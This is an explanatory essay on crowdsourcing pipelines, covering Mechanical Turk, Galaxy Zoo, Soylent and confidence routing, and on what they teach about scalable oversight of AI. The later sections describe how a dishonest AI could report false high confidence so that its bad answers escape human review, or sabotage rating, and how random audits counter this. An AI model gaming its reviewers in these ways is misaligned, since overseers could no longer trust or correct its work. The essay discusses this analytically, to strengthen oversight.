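# Crowdsourcing Pipelines That Combine People and AI as a Model for Scalable Oversight

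## Crowd work and the problem of overseeing stronger AI

Crowdsourcing means offering work, usually over the internet and in small pieces, to a large group of people whom nobody has interviewed or trained. Any one of them may be careless, mistaken or dishonest. Over about twenty years, researchers and companies have learned to get dependable results anyway by putting the same question to several people, hiding questions with known answers among the real ones, and leaving the easy cases to software. Scalable oversight is a newer problem from the field of AI safety. It is the problem of supervising an AI system whose work is too difficult or too plentiful for people to check directly. Both problems require getting a reliable verdict from unreliable judges. How many crowdsourcing methods carry over to scalable oversight depends on a few assumptions that hold well enough when strangers label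 photographs, but may fail when the thing they judge is more capable than they are.

### How a crowd task works

Suppose a company has 10,000 photographs and wants to know which of them contain a tree. The company is the requester, and anyone who does part of the job is a worker. Amazon used these terms in the rules of Mechanical Turk, for two decades the best-known marketplace of this kind. *Making Better Use of the Crowd* (Wortman Vaughan, 2018), a survey of the research, describes how the process works. The requester posts the task with its price and can restrict it to workers in a particular country, or to those whose past requesters approved more than, say, 97% of their work. Workers browse the available tasks and choose. Once the requester approves a worker's answer, the worker gets paid, typically a few cents.

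Requesters alone, not Amazon, decided within 30 days whether a piece of work deserved payment. A company that asks workers which of its photographs contain trees must judge their answers without knowing the right ones. If it checked every photograph itself, it would not need the workers. Most of the methods that researchers have developed for crowd work are ways around this problem.

Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005, naming it after an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a human player hidden in its cabinet. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the service "artificial artificial intelligence". According to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, Amazon first built it to label data for its own store, but outside requesters soon used it for other work. Kauffman (2026), who worked on the platform full time, lists surveys, data collection,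 content moderation, AI training and government work among its tasks in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*. Amazon advertised more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries, but that figure comes from a 2011 count of registrations. A 2018 estimate put the number working at any moment near 2,000.

Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026, announced on 25 August that it would close the service, and shut it down on 30 September. Its closure notice gives no reason beyond an internal "assessment". In *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, published by In These Times, long-time worker and organiser Krista Pawloski describes Amazon quietly divesting from the service for years while competitors such as Appen, Mercor and Prolific took the market. The Next Web cites Swiss research from 2023 which found that as many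 as 46% of the platform's workers were giving their tasks to AI models. A requester who paid five such workers for independent opinions might have received several answers from the same model.

Paid human judgement has outlasted the platform, though it mostly costs more now. Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor recruit people to write and grade the material on which AI companies train their models. Mercor's workforce is around 30,000 professionals a week, according to a magazine feature quoted by beSpacific, while Scale AI claims more than 700,000 graduates. The work can be close to editing. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes reporters who judge whether a model's text is clear and accurate. Pay varies widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. For work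 in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, the advertised rate was $24 an hour on one platform and $300 on another.

These jobs are also much larger than a Mechanical Turk task. 科技迷M (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (roughly, "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), describes a Mercor project on which several hundred people wrote questions that a chatbot user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of criteria for what made that answer ideal. One item took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. The worker at the centre of the story never learned whose AI the project served.

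### Human computation and hybrid pipelines

Human computation is the practice of writing programs that send the steps they cannot do to people and continue with the answers. For example, reCAPTCHA showed website visitors words from old books that character-recognition software had failed to read. By typing the words, visitors showed that they were human and helped digitise the books. Mechanical Turk made such programs easy to build because a requester's software could post tasks, collect answers and approve or reject them without a manager in between. Some writers reserve the term "human computation" for systems that combine people and machines, which excludes crowds made up only of people.

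In a hybrid pipeline, automated steps and human judgements feed into one another, often repeatedly. Software might label a million product photographs, send the doubtful ones to workers, learn from their answers and then label the rest again. Wortman Vaughan reviews hybrid systems that transcribe speech in real time, cluster items, schedule conference sessions and forecast political events, and argues that they achieve more than the AI of the time could alone. Designing such a pipeline involves decisions about routing, decomposition and aggregation. Routing is the choice of which items software handles and which go to people. Decomposition is the splitting of a task into parts that people can do or check separately, as in Find-Fix-Verify, where one group of workers finds the faults in a text, another fixes them and a third votes on the fixes. Aggregation is the rule for combining several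 verdicts on one item into one.

### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback was the first large case in which a paid crowd judged an AI's own output in order to steer it. A language model writes two answers to the same request, and a worker says which is better. From many thousands of such comparisons the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r*. The usual method assumes that the chance of a worker preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

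P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Equal scores mean that workers would split evenly between the two answers, and a 2-point lead for A means about 88% would choose it. The developer then adjusts the language model by trial and error so that its answers earn higher scores. The reward model replaces the crowd at this stage because paying people to read everything the language model writes during training would cost far too much. The result is a hybrid pipeline of people followed by two neural networks.

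科技迷M credits ChatGPT's fluency to thousands of people hired by companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI to write example replies and score the chatbot's replies. According to the same article, a worry had spread through the industry by 2025 that chatbots trained on such ratings had become very good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable to be of much use. Software was the exception, because a computer can automatically test whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, and the long lists of criteria from Mercor's workers are an attempt to create one.

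### What overseers cannot check

In a July 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike, who had worked on this problem at OpenAI, described it as a yes-or-no question with a true answer that the overseer usually cannot determine (Leike, 2024). Examples include whether a statement is true and whether a person came to harm somewhere in an AI agent's long series of actions. In 2024 a developer could still pay people to answer most such questions. Leike thought hired raters could usually tell whether a chatbot's reply was good, but expected that to end as the tasks got harder. By 2026 Surge AI was advertising Supreme Court litigators and McKinsey partners among its workforce, according to beSpacific, which suggests that specialists had already replaced ordinary crowd workers for some tasks.

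Leike uses "scalable oversight" for methods in which AI systems help people supervise. The hope is that judging work is easier than producing it, so that a person with an AI assistant can keep up with a stronger AI, and that the assistant's own job is easy enough for someone to check. The term can also mean any method for supervising AI systems whose work their overseers cannot fully check unaided. This wider sense better suits a comparison with crowds, since it includes a better voting rule whether or not an AI assists the voters.

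It is hard to test whether such a method works. A developer can run the code and see what happens, or can try sandwiching, an experiment in which non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do and experts score the result. Leike points out that both tests eventually stop working. Many questions have no outcome that anyone could safely observe, and beyond some level of difficulty no human knows enough to score the answers.

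Crowdsourcing developed to handle large amounts of work, which is a different problem from handling work that is too difficult. Almost any adult can label a photograph of a tree, so labeling a million photographs only requires more people. But if an answer contains an error that no available overseer can see, a vote among a thousand overseers will still approve it. Crowd methods can help with difficult work only if they also turn a question that people cannot answer into questions that they can.

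### Two ways to map a crowd onto an AI

Crowd work fits this problem in two ways that are easy to confuse. In the first, the developer is the requester, and the crowd, who may be people or weaker models, oversee the AI by judging its answers. In the second, the AI is the worker. It is cheap and fast, but sometimes wrong and conceivably dishonest, and the developer, again the requester, has to decide whether to accept its work.

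| Mechanism | The crowd oversee the AI | The AI is the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Picks the answers that people read | Picks the tasks that the AI does alone |
| Decomposition | Gives each overseer one small question about a long answer | Gives each copy of the AI one fragment of a job |
| Aggregation | Merges the verdicts of several overseers | Compares several models' answers to one question |
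| Test questions, with known answers | Measure how often an overseer is right | Measure how often the AI is right, or honest |
| Peer prediction, payment by comparison with other workers | Rewards careful verdicts where nobody knows the truth | Rewards honest answers where nobody knows the truth |
| Defences against collusion | Matter when the overseers are AI models themselves | Matter when copies of one model check each other |

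Routing, aggregation and sandwiching experiments matter most when the crowd oversees the AI, while test questions and defences against dishonest workers matter most when the AI is the worker. Decomposition is about equally useful in both cases. Training on human feedback belongs to both, because the crowd's judgment of an answer is also the reward used to train the AI.

Under the second mapping, the developer has some powers that no requester on Mechanical Turk had. A developer can ask the same model the same question a hundred times, with no memory of the earlier attempts, and can retrain a worker that performs badly. But a hundred copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes, so they are a poor substitute for a hundred strangers. The requester in this mapping may also understand the work less well than the worker does.

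### A thousand answers

To compare the mechanisms, suppose an AI writes 1,000 answers and 50 of them are seriously wrong. One reviewer reads them all, flagging a wrong answer 70% of the time and a right one 10% of the time. The reviewer therefore catches 35 errors, misses 15, and raises 95 false alarms among the 950 right answers.

Only 35 of the 130 flags, about 27%, mark answers that are wrong. If the developer discards every flagged answer, 870 remain and the share of wrong ones falls from 5% to 1.7%, which is a real improvement even though it loses 95 good answers. Yet the reviewer's verdict is correct on only 890 of the 1,000 answers, while someone who approved everything unread would be correct on 950. Raw accuracy is therefore a bad way to rate an overseer when errors are rare, and it becomes more misleading as the AI improves.

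With the AI as the worker, the same figures give it an approval rate of 87%. A flawless AI would score only 90% with this reviewer, so an approval threshold like those requesters set on Mechanical Turk would barely distinguish the two.

This calculation assumes that each answer is right or wrong by itself, so a reviewer can judge the answers separately. That is reasonable for 1,000 unrelated questions but doubtful for 1,000 parts of one computer program, where each part may look correct but the parts may not work together.

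A second reviewer with the same rates would catch 10 or 11 of the 15 missed errors if the two reviewers' errors are conditionally independent, meaning that for a given true answer, an error by one doesn't change the probability of an error by the other. If the first reviewer missed those 15 because they are the most plausible of the 50, the second will miss most of them too. Communication between workers already makes this condition harder to meet in human crowds. Research that Wortman Vaughan surveys found a rich communication network among workers whom requesters had assumed were isolated.

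A requester measures the rates of 70% and 10% using test questions with known answers, which are scarce for the hardest tasks. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer is honest. Most crowd methods can tolerate a few adversarial workers, who give wrong answers on purpose, as long as the majority do their best.

The last assumption is that the thing being judged does not adapt to its judges. Requesters seldom had to think about this in ordinary crowd work, because a photograph of a tree stays the same however many people look at it. But a model that learns from a reviewer's verdicts changes in response to them. In training, the 15 errors the reviewer missed earn the same reward as correct answers, and the 95 false alarms count against good answers, so the next thousand answers will contain more of the errors this reviewer fails to notice.

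## Choosing which outputs people check

The reviewer in the last example read all 1,000 answers. If the AI writes a million, people can read only a fraction, and someone has to choose which ones. Crowdsourcing pipelines usually choose by confidence routing, in which people check the items that the software labeled with the lowest confidence.

### How confidence routing works

A model first labels every item and gives each label a confidence score, ideally the probability that the label is right. With a language model, a developer can prompt for this number directly or ask the same question many times and count how often the most common answer comes up. The requester then sets a threshold, accepts the labels that score above it, and sends items below it to workers. The workers' answers become training data, the retrained model labels the remaining items again, and more of them clear the threshold.

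Suppose each of the 1,000 answers comes with a confidence score, and 35 of the 50 wrong answers are among the 200 with the lowest scores. A reviewer who notices 70% of the errors they read would catch 24 or 25 by reading those 200, compared with about 7 by reading 200 picked at random.

The requester must also decide when to stop collecting votes on an item. New votes often change the item's label at first but rarely do later. It makes sense to stop when further votes would cost more than the expected improvement is worth, but that improvement is hard to estimate.

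### Galaxy Zoo

Galaxy Zoo is a website where volunteers sort telescope images of galaxies by shape. In *Combining Human and Machine Intelligence in Large-scale Crowdsourcing*, Kamar, Hacker and Horvitz (2012) used its records of 34 million votes on 886,000 galaxies to build CrowdSynth, a system that decides whether to ask another volunteer about each galaxy. CrowdSynth uses two models trained on past votes. One predicts the galaxy's correct class from the votes so far and 453 visual features that software measured in the image. The other predicts the next volunteer's vote.

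An example shows why CrowdSynth has to look several votes ahead. Suppose a correct label is worth $1 and a galaxy is 90% likely to be elliptical. Volunteers are right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent given the galaxy's true type. If the next volunteer disagrees, the probability drops to 69%, which leaves "elliptical" as the more likely label. One more vote cannot change the label, so it is worth nothing by itself. But a second disagreement would lower the probability to 36% and reverse the label. Two disagreements in a row happen 10% of the time, and reversing the label then raises the chance of being right from 36% to 64%. Asking once, and again only if the volunteer disagrees, therefore gains 2.8 cents on average before the cost of votes. This plan uses 1.26 votes on average, so it is worthwhile if a vote costs less than about 2.2 cents.

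For real galaxies, the system may have to plan much further ahead. Kamar and colleagues found that for some galaxies, even ten identical votes in a row would not have changed the system's answer. CrowdSynth therefore simulates many possible sequences of future votes, each running until the voting ends, and compares stopping now with stopping later.

Kamar and colleagues tested CrowdSynth on 1,000 galaxies for which they already had 44,350 votes. It matched the accuracy of using every vote with 47% of them, and reached 95% accuracy with 23%. The test counted an answer as correct if it matched the class that at least 80% of a galaxy's volunteers had chosen, or "undecidable" if no class reached 80%, so it measured how well some of the votes predict the full crowd's answer. Experts agree with the full crowd's classifications more than 90% of the time, which makes this a reasonable standard for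 galaxies, but it would be a poor one for AI outputs that fool the whole crowd.

Beck, Scarlata and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating human and machine intelligence in galaxy morphology classification tasks*, let software classify some galaxies on its own. Each night their system trained a classifier on the galaxies that volunteers had finished and ran it on the rest. Galaxies that it labelled confidently enough left the queue, while the others waited for more votes or a better-trained classifier. In a replay of old Galaxy Zoo votes, people and software together classified 210,803 galaxies in 32 days of project time, at least eight times the original rate, and 93.1% of the labels matched the original ones. With a better way of counting votes but no classifier, it took 92 days to classify 226,124 galaxies, but 95.7% of the labels matched.

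Pipelines can show people the items whose labels should teach the model most, as well as those on which the model has low confidence. Walmsley, Smith and colleagues (2019) used this method, called active learning, in *Galaxy Zoo*. Training the model became the volunteers' main job with Euclid, a European space telescope that will eventually photograph about 100 million galaxies in enough detail to classify. All the Galaxy Zoo projects together had covered at most 2 million in 15 years.

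ESA's *Euclid Galaxy Zoo* described a plan in which a model called Zoobot would label the easier galaxies and pass the doubtful ones to volunteers. But for the first catalogue, Walmsley, Huertas-Company and colleagues chose the volunteers' galaxies by size and brightness (*Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)*, 2025). Nearly 10,000 people made 2.9 million annotations of 114,000 galaxies, and Zoobot learned from these to label about 380,000. Most galaxies went to five volunteers each instead of the project's usual 40, because the team expected a wide variety of examples to help the model more than precise labels would.

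The team also measured Zoobot's accuracy by collecting 25 opinions on each of 3,500 randomly chosen galaxies. Where more than 80% of volunteers agreed, Zoobot gave the same answer at least 95% of the time on every question. But about 184,000 galaxies in the catalogue belong to a fainter, smaller group that volunteers never saw. Walmsley and colleagues thought the model's labels for these galaxies looked about as good, but made no claim about their accuracy.

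### Sorting text with Alloy

Galaxy Zoo had fixed categories from the start. In *Alloy*, Chang, Kittur and Hahn use Mechanical Turk to test a system that groups short passages of text by topic without a preset list of topics. Ten workers first look through the collection for passages on different topics, highlight the words that indicate each topic and search for similar passages. The software learns from their choices which passages belong together and groups the ones it can. Another ten workers then sort the rest into existing groups or new ones.

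Alloy cost $20, at $1 a worker, compared with $71 for a simplified version of Cascade, an earlier method in which people judged every item. Alloy's groups matched an expert answer key about as well as two human annotators matched each other.

Chang and colleagues also tried assigning all twenty workers to the first stage, which gave the software more examples but left nobody to sort the items it could not place. The results were worse on all four collections where they tried this. For passages about unclogging a bathtub drain, agreement with the answer key fell from 0.76 to 0.55, where 1 is a perfect match. After the first ten workers, additional people were more useful sorting leftover items than providing more examples.

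### Routing the oversight of AI

When the items are an AI's outputs, the automatic judge may be more accurate overall than the people. Routing can still help if people do better on the particular items they receive. The gain over using the AI's verdicts alone is

gain = share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − the AI's accuracy on them)

At Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found such a gain in fact-checking. For *Human-AI Complementarity*, they collected 1,918 sentences from responses by Gemini, Google's chatbot, with trusted labels for whether each was accurate. Their AI rater searched the web for evidence and judged each sentence 50 times. The most common verdict became its answer, and the share of runs that agreed with it became its confidence. The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of crowd workers.

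On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, however, the workers were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. These sentences were 14.6% of the total, so using the workers' verdicts on them raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points, to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the measured gain is probably a little too high.

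They then tested nine ways of giving workers the AI's help on the doubtful sentences. Showing the AI's search results and quotations from its sources worked best. This raised individual workers' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. When workers also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they over-relied on the AI, reaching 86% accuracy when it was right but doing significantly worse than unaided workers when it was wrong. Showing the verdict with only a confidence score had the same effect. Showing two opposing arguments from the AI neither helped nor hurt.

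Overall accuracy reached 91.3% with majority votes from workers who saw the evidence. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, since many of the workers had done the task before. In a later round, practised workers did no better with the evidence than without it, and they did worse when they saw the AI's full output, including its verdicts and confidence.

The gain has mostly not appeared on other tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested routing on questions that included science, long documents and the detection of deception. The model alone scored 68.9% and the best combination scored 69.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. People were right where the model was wrong on 8.9% of items, so perfect routing could have added 8.9 points, but the model's confidence was a poor guide to which items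 those were.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found more room for improvement from combining people and AI, but routing items between them did not improve accuracy on average. On 3,957 safety-related items, committees of three people scored 62.5% and Anthropic's Sonnet model scored 65.3%. Always picking whichever was right would have scored 78.0%. The researchers tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-model pairing. Even when they chose the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better judge alone.

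The problem is partly that a confidence score can be accurate on average and still be useless for routing. A model that gives every answer 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match its success rate, but its scores don't show which answers to check. For routing, wrong answers need to get lower confidence than right ones. A common measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. In the running example, a confidence score that only separated the 200 doubtful answers from the other 800 would have an AUROC of about 0.76. Shi and colleagues measured 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence and 0.68 for Gemini's. On the three deception datasets that Xu and colleagues used, every confidence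 measure scored about 0.5.

Assistance also worked less well in these studies than evidence had in fact-checking. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, the committees in the study by Shi and colleagues were right 36.7% of the time by themselves and 20.6% after seeing Sonnet's three most likely answers. These were comparisons between groups, not a controlled test of the assistance, but they fit what Jain and colleagues saw when workers could read the AI's verdict. The main reason for asking people is that they may notice when the model is wrong, and they are less likely to notice after seeing its answer.

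A developer could also route the comparisons used to train a reward model. The gap between the model's scores for two answers indicates its confidence, so the developer could send near-ties to people and let the model label the rest. But some near-ties are pairs of equally good answers, where another opinion adds little. A wide gap also doesn't guarantee that the higher-scoring answer is better, because the scores predict what past raters would have preferred. This router would therefore seldom show people the flaws that past raters overlooked.

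Jain and colleagues argue that humans are by definition the more accurate judges of human preferences. That is a good reason to keep asking people which answer they prefer, but the argument doesn't extend to judging whether an answer is true.

### Errors made with high confidence

The main weakness of confidence routing is that nobody checks the errors a model makes with high confidence, often called unknown unknowns. Corrections for these errors therefore never enter the new training data, and the model may keep making them with the same confidence after retraining.

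Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine*, paid crowd workers to submit examples that they expected a model to get wrong. The reward grew with the size of the model's error, so workers earned more for mistakes the model made with high confidence. Many of these mistakes were systematic, because they came from particular kinds of input on which the model was regularly wrong. A developer can therefore use one such mistake to find many others with the same cause.

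Later projects used the same idea. In 2021 Google invited the public to search a large image collection for pictures that models get confidently wrong, according to Android Police's *machine learning faces its toughest challenge yet discerning doughnuts from bagels* (2021). Some pictures were hard for models because the subject was rare, and others because it appeared at an odd angle or in an odd setting, where a person would still recognise it at once. In *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, software summarises the model's confident predictions as readable rules, and workers start from these rules to look for cases that break them.

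Rewarding workers for finding a model's confident errors depends on someone being able to recognise those errors. Almost anyone can tell a doughnut from a bagel, but a requester who offers a reward for flaws in an advanced mathematical proof needs a way to check the claims. The requester also cannot use the submissions to estimate how common confident errors are, because workers choose which cases to submit. They could find a hundred errors in a model that is wrong once in fifty cases or once in a million.

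### Random audits

To estimate how often the confident answers are wrong, a developer has to check some of them at random. In the running example, 15 of the 50 errors are among the 800 answers that confidence routing leaves unread, an error rate of 1.9%. The chance that *n* random checks include at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − 15/800)^*n*

This reaches 95% at about 158 checks. (The formula allows the same answer to be drawn twice. Without repeats, about 144 checks are enough.) A reviewer would find three errors on average in those 158 checks, while the 200 least confident answers contain 35. The audit is therefore much less efficient than routing at catching errors, but it measures the part of the output that routing leaves unchecked. If the reviewer finds no errors in 158 checks, the developer can say with about 95% confidence that no more than 1.9% of the confident answers are wrong.

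The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every error. A reviewer who notices only 70% of them would need about 227 checks for the same chance of flagging one, and would also raise about 22 false alarms. The number of checks needed is probably higher still, since errors that a model makes confidently may also be the most convincing to people. It makes sense to spend more time on each audited answer than on an ordinary one. Walmsley and colleagues, for example, asked for 25 opinions on each of their randomly chosen galaxies and only five on most of the others.

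An audit also has to cover every kind of item the model handles. The random sample of 3,500 galaxies included none from the fainter group, so it could not measure Zoobot's accuracy on that group.

### When the AI under review supplies the confidence

In the DeepMind study, the confidence came from the fact-checking rater, not the chatbot that wrote the sentences. When a developer instead treats the AI as a worker and lets it handle the tasks it is sure about, the AI's own confidence may determine whether anyone checks its work.

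Using an AI's confidence to choose which answers people check can go wrong even if the AI isn't dishonest. If reviewers read only the low-confidence answers and the AI loses reward for each error they find, it never loses reward for a high-confidence answer, so training will tend to produce an AI that is confident about everything. A dishonest AI could also deliberately report high confidence in its bad answers. Jain and colleagues caution against fully trusting AI raters, partly because a capable AI might sabotage the rating process. Measuring confidence by asking the same question 50 times does not solve this, because an AI that gives the same false answer every time will look certain.

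A random audit is more robust, provided that the developer picks the answers after the AI has submitted them and the AI cannot predict which ones will be picked. The more errors the AI hides among its high-confidence answers, the more likely the audit is to find one. If it moved all 50 errors into the 800 high-confidence answers, the error rate there would rise to 6.25%, and 47 checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one error.

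Random checks can easily miss a single disastrous error. If only one of the 800 answers is bad, a random sample of 158 has a 20% chance of including it, and a 95% chance would require checking 760. For an AI agent that can delete a database or send money, the developer therefore needs to choose some checks by how much damage an action could do, regardless of the confidence the AI reports.

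## Splitting work among people who each see only a part

Routing gives each person a whole item, such as an image of a galaxy or a sentence to fact-check. But hardly anyone will thoroughly check a long report or a computer program for a few cents, so crowdsourcing researchers began to split the work itself. The new risk is that a worker who sees only one part may do it well and still damage the whole.

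The best-known way of splitting a job is Find-Fix-Verify. Bernstein, Little and colleagues used it in *Soylent*, a 2010 add-on for Microsoft Word that sends a writer's text to workers on Mechanical Turk. The Shortn command has them trim a passage, and Crowdproof has them correct its spelling, grammar and style.

### Find-Fix-Verify

Asking a single worker to edit a paragraph often gave bad results. Bernstein and colleagues estimated from dozens of experiments that about 30% of the work they got back on open-ended tasks (those with many acceptable answers) was poor. Some workers did as little as possible. One was given an error-filled school essay on *Of Mice and Men* and corrected the spelling of a single word. Others did too much, such as a worker who had to reword a phrase and replaced "dominant" with a string of ten synonyms. Workers also added errors, and one mistakenly described the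 novel as a movie.

Find-Fix-Verify divides editing among three groups of people. In the Find stage, ten workers read a paragraph and each mark at least one place that needs attention. The software keeps a place if at least 20% of them, or two of the ten, marked it. In the Fix stage, three to five workers see the whole paragraph with that place highlighted and propose a change. They can edit only the highlighted part. In the Verify stage, three to five new workers see the proposals in random order and vote. In Crowdproof, they vote for the best proposal to choose one default correction. Shortn has them flag the bad proposals instead, so that the writer has many usable rewrites of different lengths to choose from.

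The 20% rule is far more lenient than a majority vote. Suppose each worker has a 30% chance of marking a certain error, and the ten decide independently. The chance that at least two of them mark it is

1 − 0.7^10 − 10 × 0.3 × 0.7^9 ≈ 0.85

whereas six or more would mark it only about 5% of the time. The rule still removes most stray complaints, since a place that each worker has a 5% chance of marking gets through only 9% of the time. The same is true, however, of a real error that only one reader in twenty would notice. A Find stage helps with errors that a fair number of people can see, and does little for those that almost everyone misses.

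Bernstein and colleagues separated finding errors from fixing them because a worker who does both will pick the easiest error and leave the rest. In the Fix stage, workers have to edit the passage they are given. The separation also lets the software identify competing edits for the same problem and offer them to the writer as alternatives. Even if 30% of proposals are bad, the chance that three independent ones are all bad is under 3%. Workers who proposed an edit may not vote in the Verify stage, so they cannot approve their own work.

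On five test documents, Shortn cut the text to between 78% and 90% of its original length. The average paragraph cost $1.41, of which $0.55 went to finding, $0.48 to fixing and $0.38 to verifying. Crowdproof cost $3.40 a paragraph, because its test texts were full of errors. A typical shortening took just under two minutes of work, plus 18.5 minutes of waiting for workers to accept the tasks. Paragraphs from a highly technical paper took between two and eight hours.

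### Checking compared with producing

The hope behind scalable oversight is that judging work is easier than doing it, and Soylent provided some early evidence for this. Bernstein and colleagues identified 49 errors in five badly written texts. Crowdproof's workers found 33 of them, Word's grammar checker found 15, and the two together found 40. The workers then fixed 29 of the 33, even though 28 of the 62 different corrections they proposed were ungrammatical. Bernstein and colleagues took this as a sign that workers are much better at verifying than at writing.

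The comparison probably makes the writers look worse than they were. The list of 62 counts each different correction once. If four workers made the same good correction and a fifth made a bad one, half the entries would be bad, although only one of the five workers had gone wrong. The voters also had a fairly easy job, since they only had to see that one edit was better than the others.

Shortn's voters had to decide whether each rewrite was acceptable, and they did much worse. Of 126 proposed rewrites, 37 were ungrammatical. The vote removed 19 of these, but also 15 of the 89 good ones. It was therefore wrong on 33 rewrites, or 26%, compared with 29% if every rewrite had been approved. The vote still improved the text by reducing the share of bad rewrites from 29% to 20%. Voters may have wrongly flagged some good rewrites because the instructions required each of them to flag at least one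 for its style and at least one for changing the meaning, even if all of them were fine.

People who oversee an AI must often accept or reject a single answer, as Shortn's voters do. A developer can make the job more like Crowdproof's by asking the AI for several answers and letting people pick the best. But that only helps if at least one answer is good, and their choice of the best one does not show whether any of them is.

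Both sets of voters could also see how each edit fitted the surrounding text, and they knew the language, so they could recognise most errors once they looked in the right place. The pipeline did badly when workers could not recognise the errors. Workers who did not know what a GUI (a graphical user interface) was could not tell that a student learning English had meant "GUIs", and they found only 5 of the 12 errors in that student's text.

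Having ten people check a text helps catch errors missed through inattention, but it doesn't supply knowledge they all lack. Crowdproof caught a grammatical error in the Soylent paper that Word's grammar checker, the paper's eight authors and its six reviewers had all overlooked.

### Working in sequence or in parallel

In Find-Fix-Verify, the workers within each stage do not see one another's answers. Another approach is to pass a single draft from one worker to the next. *TurKit*, by Little, Chilton and colleagues, presents a toolkit for programming both approaches. A TurKit program can have one worker write a paragraph, have the next improve it, have several others vote on which version to keep, and repeat. It can bar writers from voting on their own text, as Soylent does. It also stores every answer, so a programmer can rerun a crashed program without paying for the same work twice. The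 29,731 pieces of work done for twenty TurKit programs cost about $365, a little over a cent each.

*Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes*, by Little, Chilton and colleagues, compared having workers build on each other's work with having them work alone, on three kinds of task. In one, six workers took turns improving a description of a photograph, while six others each wrote one alone and voters picked the best. Across 30 photographs, the descriptions written in turns were rated 7.9 out of 10 on average, against 7.4 for those written alone. They were also longer, at 336 characters against 241, and the extra length was enough to explain the higher ratings.

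The second task was inventing names for six fictional companies. Workers who could see earlier suggestions produced slightly better names on average, rated 6.4 against 6.2, but for four of the six companies, the best name came from someone working alone. People who saw earlier names tended to copy them. When the first worker put "chat" into all five names for an online chat company, the next two workers did the same.

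Copying did the most damage when workers had to decipher blurred text, because each guess affects how people read the words around it. One passage began "Please do not touch anything in this house". An early worker in the sequence read the opening as "Please do ask", later workers filled in words that fit that reading, and the result made just enough sense that nobody started over. After sixteen workers, only 30% of the words were right. Several people who saw the same passage without earlier guesses read it almost perfectly. Over all 12 passages, the two methods did about equally well, with 65% of words correct in sequence and 62% in parallel.

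In a thesis on these methods, Little describes the sequence as getting stuck in local maxima, which are versions that every small change makes worse, although a very different version would be better. Overseers who check an AI's long argument one after another could get stuck in the same way if each reads the next step in light of what the others have already accepted. Little and colleagues suggest starting several sequences separately and continuing only the best, which keeps one bad guess from reaching everyone.

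### Putting the parts back together

Soylent starts with an existing text, but a crowd writing one from scratch also needs a plan. *Power-up! What Can Generative Models Do for Human Computation Workflows?* (Allen, He and Gadiraju, 2023) lists several systems for this, including CrowdForge, a framework for complex tasks whose parts depend on one another. CrowdForge takes its structure from MapReduce, a way of spreading a large computation over many machines. To produce an article, one worker first partitions the job by writing an outline. In the map step, several workers each supply one fact for each heading. In the reduce step, another worker turns the facts under a heading into a paragraph, and the software joins the paragraphs.

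CrowdForge was used to produce five articles about New York City, which took an average of 36 small tasks and cost an average of $3.26 each. Other workers rated these articles 4.01 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.75 for articles by single writers who were paid about the same total amount and 3.95 for the Simple English Wikipedia entry. The raters judged the use of facts, the grammar, the structure and how much they liked the article. Nobody checked whether the facts were true, so the ratings show that a crowd can write a readable article from small pieces, but not that the article is reliable.

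The outline was the weak point. A single worker wrote each one, and in one of the five articles a bad outline harmed everything that later workers built on it. Errors can add up quickly in a long chain. Suppose a job has 20 steps, each step independently goes right 95% of the time, and any error ruins the result. The job then succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95^20). If someone checks each step and gets 70% of the errors corrected, the success rate rises to about 74% (0.985^20).

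Checking each step doesn't catch faults that appear only when the steps are combined. In one technical text shortened with Shortn, a sentence described two things in the same form, each with a short name in brackets. One worker removed the brackets from one description, and another removed the main phrase from the other. Each cut was reasonable alone, but the two halves of the sentence no longer matched. Kittur (2015), who also worked on CrowdForge, notes in a commentary on Soylent that quality can suffer when a change affects a large area of text or several related places. The same problem occurs in a computer program when two functions are written with contradictory assumptions about the data they share.

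Knowledge Accelerator, a later system from Kittur's group and Bosch, keeps the overall plan in software. It combines many small contributions into answers to practical questions, such as how to unclog a bathroom drain. The researchers argue that a computer can guide such a project, often better than a person can (Schaffhauser, 2016, *Research Project Mixes Humans and Machines for Better Crowdsourcing*). The system's answers received ratings close to or above those of well-regarded reference sources. Bosch planned to extend it to diagnostic and repair services (Carnegie Mellon University, 2016). The software can coordinate the work without understanding the subject because its designers have already decided which steps an answer requires and what each worker will see. This is possible for how-to articles, which mostly share the same structure, but much harder for work that nobody has done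 before.

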